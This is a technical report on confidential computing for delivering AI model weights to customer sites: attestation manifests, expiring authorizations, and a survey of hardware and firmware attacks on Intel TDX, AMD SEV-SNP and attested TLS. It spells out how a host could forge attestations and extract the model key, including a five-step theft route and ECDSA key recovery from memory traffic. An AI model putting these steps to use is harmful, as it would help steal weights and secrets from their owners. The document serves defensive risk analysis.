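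Siddique explained the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software and specifies the evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign it. The service stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise a customer could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it as the policy.

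The release ties the attestation to a one-time key, as described earlier. The manifest mainly adds a common format that different companies could use and a requirement that the protected software renew its authorization at regular intervals after release. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and erase the model key.

The public demonstration tests much less than the full design. It runs the key-release service and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The program released the key when Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, but not after Siddique changed the measurement. The 91 tests also use invented certificates for the CPU and skip the cryptographic checks for the GPU, so they can show that the rules work as written but not that any hardware keeps data confidential.

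According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real attestations, but they do not test whether a hostile host can get around those attestations. OPAQUE cites published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

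### What an expiring authorization does

Suppose an authorization lasts for a time $L$, and a site last renewed it at time $r$. An honest virtual machine that cannot renew again stops the model by $r + L$. In the exposure window defined earlier, the owner starts to reject unpatched machines at $t_2$ and the model shuts down at $t_3$, so

$$t_3 - t_2 \leq L,$$

provided that every renewal requires a new attestation. This is how daily attestation reduced the last part of the window from 60 days to one. Without a new attestation, a renewal shows only that the owner has not withdrawn permission, and a machine with an old flaw could keep renewing.

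Stopping the model is also not quite enough. Siddique describes erasing the key, but the weights are in GPU memory, so the owner's software should erase them too. Siddique warns that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the memory is empty.

All of this depends on code inside the virtual machine that checks the authorization and acts on the result. The weights contain no such code, so a copy can run in other software that never requests a renewal, even after the authorization expires.

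The effect of a refused renewal therefore depends on what the host has done before:

| Situation at the site | What happens when the owner refuses renewal |
|---|---|
| The host has taken nothing, and the virtual machine works as designed | The model stops within $L$, and the machine erases the key and the weights |
| The host has the model key and the old ciphertext | The official copy stops, but the host can still decrypt the ciphertext |
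| The host has copied the readable weights | The official copy stops, but the stolen one keeps running |
| The host has paused the virtual machine | Nothing changes until it resumes, because the code that erases the weights is not running |
| The host obtained the key with a forged attestation | No honest machine exists that could stop or erase anything |

The host decides when the virtual machine runs, so it could pause the machine before the authorization expires, leave the weights in GPU memory and wait for a new exploit. Siddique says deployments need a suitable time source. A clock that the host cannot turn back would let an uncompromised machine detect the expiry when it resumed, but would not protect a machine that the host attacks while it is paused.

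A host with a stolen attestation key could renew on schedule, and the owner's log would show nothing wrong. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not reveal whether an attacker has extracted the key that made it.

Short authorizations can also interrupt service for honest customers. If $L$ is one day and the key-release service is down for two days, all 20 sites lose the model. A longer $L$ makes outages less disruptive but gives a rejected machine more time with the weights.

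### Which companies deliver weights this way

NVIDIA names two model companies that use confidential GPUs on customers' premises to protect weights from the host. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division and the developer of Grok, works with Dell to protect proprietary weights and customers' data on Blackwell GPUs. Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' audio encrypted during use at regulated companies.

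NVIDIA, which sells the chips, wrote these descriptions of its partners. It does not say which models the companies have delivered or how many customers have them, so the descriptions are reasonable evidence that the product is on sale but little evidence of how widely customers use it.

NVIDIA also offers a version called confidential bare metal, in which an AI lab operates a whole dedicated server itself. The infrastructure provider has no administrator role on the machine but still has physical access, so the exclusion of physical attacks matters just as much.

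Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has a different aim, which is to hide customers' data from both the cloud provider and itself, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. On 16 September 2026 it added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, said that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

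The same protection probably hides Cohere's weights from the cloud provider, since the weights are in the same protected memory. But the customers do not run the machines, so Model Vault does not deliver weights to them. NVIDIA also says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is designed to keep users' requests private, even from Apple.

| Deployment | Who runs the machines | Are the weights meant to be hidden from the host? | Is user data meant to be hidden from the model's provider? |
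|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI with Dell | Enterprise customers | Yes | Yes, by keeping it in the customer's environment |
| Deepgram with Fortanix | Regulated companies | Yes | Yes, by keeping it in the customer's environment |
| Cohere's Model Vault | A cloud provider | Probably, as a side effect | Yes, this is the main purpose |

If a hardware flaw let hosts read protected memory, Cohere would have to worry about its cloud providers' staff, but its customers would still have only network access to the model. SpaceXAI and Deepgram would have to worry about every customer whose machines had received the weights. The flaw could also have exposed prompts that Cohere's customers had already sent, and patching the servers would not make leaked prompts or weights secret again.

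## 2025–2026: Physical attacks that no update can fix

Intel's grace periods matter only for flaws that an update can fix. From September 2025, researchers published four attacks in which someone opens the server and fits an interposer between the processor and a memory module. This device records or alters the traffic between them. All four attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in these chips, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

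### What server processors gave up

The first SGX processors, made for PCs, protected an enclave's memory in three ways. Encryption hid the contents, an integrity check detected alterations, and replay protection detected when an older copy had been put back. An old copy still decrypts correctly, so the processor tracked the latest version with a tree of counters and kept the top of the tree on the chip, out of an attacker's reach.

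The tree becomes expensive as memory grows. In a paper that Intel first published in March 2021, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel wanted to go from 512 MB to 1 TB, which is 2,048 times as much. Since

$$8^3 = 512 < 2048 < 8^4 = 4096,$$

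the tree would have needed four more levels. The processor has to fetch parts of the tree from memory in addition to the data itself, which slows programs down, and the tree takes up memory too.

Johnson and colleagues at Intel therefore dropped the tree for servers and kept only encryption, which adds a small delay to each memory access. They added other checks to stop software attacks. A bit stored next to each line of memory records whether an enclave wrote it, and firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses point to the same memory location. These checks do little against someone who can tamper with the wires.

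TDX has a default mode, called logical integrity, and an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, which adds a short authentication code to each line of memory. Intel (2026) describes what each mode protects in a technical paper from April. The table compares both modes with the original SGX, as Johnson and colleagues describe it.

| Protection against physical attack | Original SGX | TDX, default mode | TDX, cryptographic integrity |
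|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replay protection | Yes | No | No |

The optional mode cannot provide replay protection because the code does not depend on time. In simplified form, the processor stores with each ciphertext $C$ at address $a$ the code

$$t = \text{MAC}(k, C, a).$$

If an attacker leaves an old $C$ and its old $t$ in place, the two still match. The mode also takes up memory space otherwise used for error correction, so operators who switch it on lose some reliability.

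### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

The encryption only partly protects confidentiality because it is deterministic. As in the HyperTheft attack on AMD's SEV, the same value written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's paper compares this to a codebook. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and someone who watches a block for long enough can build a dictionary of the ciphertexts that appear there.

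A dictionary is little help in reading the weights themselves, because sixteen bytes of weights can take up to $2^{128}$ values and an observer has no list of likely ones. A random model key is just as hard to look up. Code that computes with a secret key is an easier target, because it often handles a small set of known values in an order that depends on the key.

Digital signatures are the important case. To sign a message with the common ECDSA method, a program picks a secret one-time number $k$ and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then splits $k$ into pieces of a few bits and looks up the entry for each piece. If the pieces are 4 bits long, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 lookups. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of each entry can recognize which one the program uses at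 every step and work out $k$.

The permanent private key $d$ follows from $k$. If $h$ is the hash of the message, $n$ a public constant and $(r, s)$ the signature, then

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n, \quad \text{so} \quad d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

Everything on the right of the second equation is public except $k$. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key by observing a single signing operation.

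Programmers can make such attacks harder by mixing random values into the data their programs write to memory. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just makes the dictionary larger. The program has to vary the data on every write, which takes extra memory. A model's owner could do this in its own software, but not in the Intel enclaves that sign attestations.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

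The four attacks differ in whether the interposer only listens or also interferes:

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | Autumn 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic | Discards writes |
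| Affected platforms | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. TDX machines use DDR5, so the two earlier attacks did not reach them.

The WireTap attack exploited deterministic encryption to extract an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap researchers used forged attestations against four blockchain networks. One of them, Secret Network, accepted their fake node on its test network and sent it the consensus seed. The researchers recommended that such networks stop admitting strangers as trusted nodes.

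Battering RAM, from a team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, interferes with the memory instead. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the firmware's check for duplicate addresses. Later it "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations," according to the researchers' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

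This was enough to fool attestation on AMD machines. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the researchers captured the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's security processor then decrypted a valid measurement and attested the malicious machine as genuine.

The same group had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes. KU Leuven presented Battering RAM as evidence that the underlying hardware was still exposed. SecurityWeek reported that its inventors confirmed no software or firmware update could patch it. Both vendors replied that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models. Intel added that a multi-key encryption feature on some Xeons could offer additional protection.

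Separate keys help against redirection because data copied from one virtual machine to another decrypts to noise. But encryption under each key is still deterministic, so separate keys don't hinder an attacker who only observes the encrypted data.

### TEE.fail: a valid signature from any machine

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 on 28 October 2025. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and they write that hobbyists could do the same. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, which a host already does. The attack takes three minutes according to a news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to the Ritual engineer.

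The researchers attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors. In its announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected.

The researchers' most valuable result was a certification key, which they took from a machine with the highest status, "UpToDate". Intel issues a certificate for this key, and an Intel enclave uses the key to certify attestation keys created on the same machine. SGX and TDX both depend on it, so anyone who holds it can create an attestation key, certify it and sign SGX or TDX attestations on any computer.

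In the running example, a host with such a key can get the model key without running a TEE at all:

1. The host copies the expected measurements and version numbers from an honest attestation, which it can obtain by starting the owner's virtual machine normally once.
2. It asks the key-release service for the model key and receives a nonce.
3. It generates its own one-time key pair on an ordinary computer, puts the hash of the public key and the nonce into a false report, and signs it.
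4. The service finds a valid certificate chain, correct measurements, current versions and a fresh nonce. It encrypts the model key to the host's public key.
5. The host decrypts the model key, then decrypts the 1 TB file it already has on disk.

Each check in step 4 works as designed. The attestation is still bound to the one-time key, but the thief now holds that key and can use it to obtain the model key. The owner's software, which was meant to erase the model key, forbid copies and stop after a day, never runs.

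According to the Ritual engineer, TEE.fail showed that an attestation with nonsensical measurements still verified as "UpToDate". That status describes only the platform. An owner who also compared the software measurements would have rejected the attestation, but a real thief would copy the correct values and pass that check.

A stranger with a certification key would find it harder to get the decrypted weights than one of the 20 hosts would. The model key is useless without the encrypted weights, which only the hosts have, whereas anyone could download Secret Network's encrypted data. But, as with Foreshadow, a host can use a key that someone else extracted from another machine.

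### Borrowing another machine's GPU attestation

The key-release service also requires a GPU attestation. TEE.fail did not extract a key from any NVIDIA chip, but the researchers didn't need one because they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

The GPU's signature shows that a genuine confidential GPU somewhere produced the evidence recently. In an honest deployment, the owner's software inside the confidential virtual machine collects that evidence from the GPU it will use, and the CPU's attestation shows that this software is running. If the CPU's attestation is false, there is no reliable proof that the evidence came from the GPU that will be used. A thief could presumably forward the service's nonce to any machine with a suitable GPU and return the answer, so a fresh nonce wouldn't help.

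Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX machines. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. If the CPU's key has leaked, requiring GPU attestation as well as CPU attestation therefore makes the weights no safer. The thief needs only brief access to one real confidential GPU, and can then run the stolen model on any GPUs with enough memory.

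### Leaks from a genuine TEE

TEE.fail can also extract secrets from an enclave that is running the approved software. The researchers showed this on Secret Network by monitoring a genuine node's memory and extracting the private key it used to receive the network's master key. This gave them the master key without needing the machine's attestation keys, though they could also have forged an attestation to join the network.

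The model key could leak in the same way. In the running example, a virtual machine uses its one-time private key to open the message from the key-release service. The private key exists only briefly, but a single use may be enough to expose it if the code processes it through a lookup table. A host could restart the virtual machine whenever it was ready to observe another delivery.

Ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors stops a malicious host's software from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone with physical access from reading the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and memory. By reading that traffic, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptographic library inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was written to take the same time whatever the key, which defends against timing attacks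 but does not change what appears in memory.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledges the finding but says it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

### DDRop

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, as the first attack to interfere with DDR5 memory rather than only observe it, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX machine. The interposer drops chosen writes, so the old contents stay in memory and the processor later reads them as if they were new.

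*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for its DDR5 interposer at $159 per device when building ten, not counting research and labor. Someone has to visit the machine once, for a few minutes, and after that the host carries out the attack entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. The team has published its designs, so later attackers will not have to repeat the research.

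On TDX, the trusted firmware keeps tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. The researchers blocked the writes that should have cleared a new table, so it kept entries they had prepared. This gave a virtual machine they controlled access to any address in the server's memory.

They used this access in two ways. In TDX's default mode, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory unencrypted. The setting is encrypted under a key they did not have, so whatever they wrote there decrypted to noise, with a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If the host can keep trying and the attempts are independent, the chance of success after $n$ attempts is

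$$1 - 0.5^n,$$

or more than 99% after seven. The researchers then copied the memory and put the original ciphertext back. The victim kept running, and its attestation did not change.

For model weights, this leak exposes much more than a dictionary of ciphertexts does. The confidential virtual machine's memory can hold the model key, if the owner's software has not yet erased it, and the session key that would decrypt a recorded transfer of the weights to the GPU. This is an inference from what De Meulemeester and colleagues could read, since they did not test a machine that was serving a model.

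In their other demonstration, the researchers forged an attestation without stealing any key. They started a virtual machine running software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with a legitimate machine's measurement. The processor then signed the false measurement. This also works in cryptographic integrity mode, because the attacker is changing data that belongs to its own virtual machine. That optional mode is still worth requiring, since it blocks the attack on other virtual machines' debug settings.

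A host can therefore reach the model key by three routes, and they leave the owner with different evidence:

| How the host gets the model key | Where the attestation comes from | What the owner's log shows | What revocation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a false attestation with a stolen certification key | Any computer | A valid release, under the identity of the machine whose key leaked | Stop that key, if Intel learns of the theft |
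| Forges the measurement of its own virtual machine | The host's real processor | A valid release to the right processor | Little, since no key has leaked and the processor looks normal |
| Reads the owner's genuine virtual machine | The host's real processor | A valid release, with nothing false in it | Stop later releases, if the owner becomes suspicious |

One response to TEE.fail is to release weights only to a list of known processors. This would make the first route harder but would not affect the other two.

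### Why TCB recovery does not work here

After SGAxe, Intel could release new microcode, give patched machines new keys and reject all the old ones. That works when the new version lacks the flaw. An update does not stop an interposer attack, because the machine still sends the same kind of ciphertext over the same wires. The key-release service therefore cannot use a version number to identify a machine that resists the attack, however high it sets the minimum.

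Johnson and colleagues describe the certification key as depending on the machine's TCB version, so a recovery update that changes the processor's version should eventually make a stolen key out of date. But a host that still has the machine can install that update and extract the new key. After a recovery that changes only the TDX module, such as recovery 21, the thief could probably keep using the stolen key, because the module's version is part of the report that the thief fills in.

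Intel could also rewrite its signing enclaves so that they never write the same secret-dependent values twice, and use a TCB recovery to retire the old enclaves. This might protect certification keys against TEE.fail, but it would not protect keys inside customers' own software, which Chuang and colleagues attacked directly. It also would not stop DDRop, which doesn't rely on recognizing ciphertexts.

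The exposure window therefore has no natural end. In the earlier formula, the day $t_2$ on which the owner's service starts to reject flawed machines never comes, and each site stays exposed from the delivery of the model key until it shuts the model down or replaces the hardware with something better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 20 sites has an independent 2% chance per year of a successful physical attack. The chance of at least one theft is

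$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

after one year and about 70% after three. Patching would have flattened that curve for Downfall or ÆPIC Leak, but here only removing the weights does.

A previous owner of a second-hand processor could also have extracted its certification key months or years before installation and kept it for later. Elod raised this possibility in a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, and asked whether Intel offered a way to replace the key, and whether locking the machine away after an inspection would then be enough. The post had no replies.

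### What Intel offers for one leaked key

Intel can revoke an individual machine's certificate, and did so after the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a key they had extracted. On its forum, Intel told verifiers to download a revocation list issued after 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. The bot's attestations should fail against the new list but still pass against an old one, including the copy packaged with the bot's sample verification tool.

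This makes the revocation list as important to the owner of the weights as the list of current versions. The key-release service should not take either list from a cache that a host controls. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft, and a host, unlike the bot's makers, would have no reason to publish its forged attestation. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to tell its security team.

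The operator of a machine can also delete its platform keys and register it again. Johnson and colleagues explain that a server with several processors generates its shared root keys at random when someone first sets it up. If the operator deletes those keys, Intel treats the machine as a new platform, with a new certification key. An honest buyer of a used server could do this to stop relying on a key the seller might have copied.

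A reset does not by itself cancel the old certificate, though. The seller could keep signing attestations as the old platform until Intel revoked the certificate, and a key-release service with no list of expected machines would accept them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a planned Intel system in which operators vouch for particular platforms, so that a reset would also invalidate the old identity. The specification exists, but Intel had not released the tools when the essay appeared. A reset does not help if the current host is dishonest, because that host can extract the new key too.

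TEE.fail reports no known use of the attack in the wild. As with SGAxe, this is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because an interposer that only records traffic leaves nothing unusual in the owner's logs.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say they do not promise that their TEEs will protect against these attacks. Intel repeated this position in its announcement on TEE.fail. According to the Ritual engineer, Intel did not assign the attack an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

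There is a reasonable case for this. Johnson and colleagues described the loss of integrity and replay protection and the limit on confidentiality in 2021, more than four years before TEE.fail. Without these tradeoffs, protected memory would have been too small or too slow for most cloud customers, leaving them with no TEE. The companies also expected these processors to be kept in guarded buildings. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. Installing an interposer there would require several people to take part or ignore it, and any of them might report it.

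On this view, the TEE protects customers from hacked host software and remote administrators, and the data center's physical security protects them from people who would tamper with the hardware. Neither has to be perfect. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, sees its purpose as making it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. The Ritual engineer quotes Glaze as saying that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is the wrong goal.

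The researchers reply that customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues point to technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and police or governments that compel access. Chuang and colleagues found that vendors assume a trustworthy data center, while many applications are designed to avoid trusting whoever runs it. Vendors have encouraged such uses in how they describe TEEs. Johnson and colleagues wrote that cloud operators would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data," whether the disclosure would be intentional or not.

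Dan Goodin of Ars Technica criticized all three chipmakers, including NVIDIA, for how they present the exclusion. Wombatech reproduced his article as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

The vendors have the better argument when the host is a cloud provider that rents machines to thousands of customers and would lose its business if it stole from one of them. Their argument is much weaker for the 20 sites, where the hosts control the machine rooms and no independent guard protects the servers from them. The vendors are honest about the exclusion, but an owner who accepts it has no technical protection against a host willing to spend $159 on parts and find someone who can use them.

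## 2026: Software flaws in confidential virtual machines and their patches

In 2026 researchers also published flaws that let a malicious host break into a confidential virtual machine using only software. Intel and AMD do promise protection against such attacks, and they can usually fix the flaws with new firmware. TCB recovery should therefore work much better against these flaws than against TEE.fail or DDRop.

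Owners have many such fixes to track. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published over 50 advisories in November 2026, covering more than 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

### Google's review of Intel TDX

Google engineers worked with Intel to look for flaws in TDX during the second and third quarters of 2025, and published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* in February 2026. They concentrated on version 1.5 of the TDX module, which can move a running virtual machine to another server (live migration) and run virtual machines inside a confidential one. Its new features added 34,862 lines of code. The engineers had the source code and a TDX server for testing, and used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis.

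Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module and found several vulnerabilities, but Google's engineers found five new ones. Four could leak the module's memory and had severity scores of 4.1 to 4.4 out of 10. The fifth scored 7.9 and gave the host complete access to a virtual machine.

That flaw involved debug mode, which DDRop also exploited. The module is supposed to keep debugging off in any virtual machine that can migrate. It checked the setting on arrival but not at the end of the import, and the host could change it in between. The host could then read the key that protected the migrating data, which included the virtual machine's whole memory. One server could be both source and destination, so the host could start a migration, leave it unfinished and keep reading memory while the original virtual machine ran.

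The attack works only on virtual machines that allow migration, and the attestation shows whether they do. An owner who refused to send model keys to machines that allow migration was protected from this flaw even before it was found. The owner probably has little need for live migration, because the 20 customer sites are fixed.

Intel sent customers the corrected module between September and December 2025. Since February 2026, TCB recovery 21 has let owners who use the early data recognize updated machines. Google's engineers warned that a badly configured migration policy could still let a virtual machine move from a patched server to a vulnerable one. In that case, the owner's check before releasing the key would have covered only the patched server.

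Friendly reviewers found the flaws before any known misuse, and Intel shipped the fix before publication. But Google and Intel probably knew about the flaws more than four months before the public did, and the vulnerable code was already in production when the review began.

Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its own confidential-computing customers. This is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited them at the 20 sites, because Google is the host in its own cloud and cannot inspect servers on other companies' premises. The review also left out the enclave that signs attestations and the closed-source code that checks the platform's configuration, so there are probably more than five flaws.

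### AMD's table of memory owners

NVIDIA and Fortanix validated their on-premises design on a server with AMD processors, so flaws in SEV-SNP matter directly to owners of weights. SEV-SNP depends on a separate security processor inside the chip, which fills in the Reverse Map Table at start-up. This table records the owner of each page of memory and the access allowed to it. A host that can corrupt the table can give itself access to a confidential virtual machine.

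*RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP with a single write to the table, on all three generations of AMD processors that support it (Zen 3, 4 and 5). Researchers at ETH Zurich then developed a family of attacks on Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries data between parts of the chip. In each case, the host could change a network setting that the security processor relied on:

| Attack | Made public | What failed | AMD's severity score |
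|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | The host could misroute the security processor's writes, so they never reached memory | 5.9 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | The host could redirect the security processor's reads and writes into the chip's control network | 5.9 and 8.5, for two flaws |
| Staleus | June 2026 | The host could make the security processor use old data from memory while newer data sat in the processor's caches | 4.0 |
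| Mior | November 2026 | The host could send the security processor's reads and writes to a device it controlled | Not given here |

The first three dates are those of AMD's advisories. The May advisory, AMD (2026), does not name BreakFAST, but the flaws and credited researchers appear to match.

AMD's severity scores for Fabricked and Staleus seem to understate the risk to an owner of model weights. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes Fabricked only as a threat to a virtual machine's integrity. But in *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) report that they could read and write the victim's memory and forge attestations.

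The disagreement over Staleus is sharper. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, practical exploitation requires precise timing, and the harm is again to integrity. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report in *Staleus* a 100% success rate on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor. They could turn on debug mode in a running virtual machine and read all its memory. They ran the attack, so their account is probably the better guide to what a capable host could do. Both flaws scored below 7, so an owner who tightened the release policy only for scores of 7 or more would have ignored them.

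The flaw with the score of 8.5 could let the host run its own code on the security processor, which signs the attestations. A host that did this might also be able to copy the attestation key for that firmware version. AMD's versioned keys should limit the damage to that version, as long as the chip's fused secret stays hidden.

Other parts of AMD's processors have had flaws too. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on SEV-SNP through the stack engine, a component of the processor core that helps track where a program keeps its temporary data.

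### Fixes that arrived before the advisories

On 26 November 2025, AMD gave server makers one firmware package for its EPYC 9005 processors that fixed Fabricked, Staleus and the two flaws in the May advisory. AMD published the three advisories 139, 167 and 195 days later. A site that installed the package promptly was protected well before the public learned of the attacks.

An owner who waited for each advisory before raising the minimum version would have kept sending model keys to vulnerable machines during those months. It would be safer to raise the minimum once server makers have had time to distribute each new AMD firmware release, even if AMD has not yet explained what the release fixes.

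The owner also has to know which component's version to check for each flaw. For the EPYC 9005, AMD lists minimums of version 5 of the SEV-SNP firmware for Fabricked and version 2 of a different component for the May flaws. For the older EPYC 7003, AMD lists a "mitigation bit" as well as a version number, so a service that compares only version numbers may miss part of the requirement.

AMD gives no such value for Staleus. Its fix came in the same package as those for Fabricked and the May flaws, so the version numbers for those flaws are indirect evidence that the Staleus fix is installed. But AMD does not say that owners can rely on them. It would help if every advisory included a value that owners could check.

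### Mior

Mior attacks the same table as Fabricked, but through a separate flaw. At start-up, the host diverts the security processor's writes from the server's main memory to a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them. The card returns the right values, so start-up finishes without errors. But part of the real table remains uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table from changes.

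The researchers used this to turn on debugging in a confidential virtual machine whose owner had disabled it. They could then read and change its memory. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, and AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent it.

The researchers also started a malicious virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation described software it was not running. According to *Mior* (2026), the host can forge valid attestation reports this way. A host could use such a machine to request the model key, as with TEE.fail.

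Mior can also change memory, so erasing the model key after loading would not be enough to protect the weights. The host could probably alter the software that controls the GPU and make it copy the weights back, though the researchers did not test this on a machine serving a model.

The attack requires control of the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines), the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card. This could be difficult for one dishonest employee at a cloud provider, but a customer who owns the server controls all three. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand Mior.

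The researchers ran Mior on only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but could not change the BIOS on those machines.

AMD's list of fixes for Mior includes SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attack became public in the week of 13 November. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December and told customers to get the BIOS update from those makers. If server makers then take 52 days, the median in the earlier study of BIOS updates, sites would receive the update in late January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an owner who insists on the complete fix has to refuse every affected site, even those that install updates the day they appear.

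Once sites have the fix, version checks should stop a host from using Mior to obtain another model key. The attack falsifies the software measurement, but unpatched firmware cannot compute a newer version's attestation key. This is the main difference from DDRop, which also lets a host falsify a measurement but works whatever version the machine reports.

### Skyfall

Skyfall leaks data from the small, fast cache next to each processor core. To save time, an AMD core uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the core may briefly use data from the wrong one. Attackers can recover some of that data from its effect on the timing of instructions. Researchers had disclosed this type of leak, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025, and AMD had released mitigations.

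The mitigations were incomplete. *SKYFALL* reports that the processor also computes these hashes for physical and internal addresses, while earlier attacks had used only the virtual addresses that ordinary programs use. If the host deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache without the usual cleanup, and the host can read it. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671.

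The team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They made the key easier to capture by changing the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The Hacker News reports that in a real attack, the host could instead use a known technique to run the virtual machine in small steps until the key appeared.

A model key is much like a disk-encryption key. Decrypting the terabyte takes about 72 seconds on one core at the speed given earlier, and the registers probably hold the key, or values an attacker could use to calculate it, for much of that time. Erasing the key afterwards would not protect it from a host that attacks during loading.

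Skyfall gives only limited read access to virtual-machine memory, so it seems poorly suited to copying the weights directly. But a host that has the encrypted weights needs only the model key to decrypt them.

AMD lists microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November. As with Mior, the researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, so it is uncertain how many hosts could repeat it.

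### Attested connections that end at another machine

New firmware cannot fix a flaw in the protocol that the key-release service uses to contact the site. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported such a flaw in attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with an attestation. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a client's connection to a compromised machine without the client detecting the diversion.

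The protocol establishes that approved software is running on genuine hardware, but not where that hardware is. The researchers tested seven methods of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying one machine's attestation over a connection that ended at another machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. Affected products include Edgeless Systems' confidential-computing product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

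A host could use a patched machine's attestation to get the key to the model weights sent to a machine that would fail the check. Every signature and version number would be correct because they would come from the patched machine.

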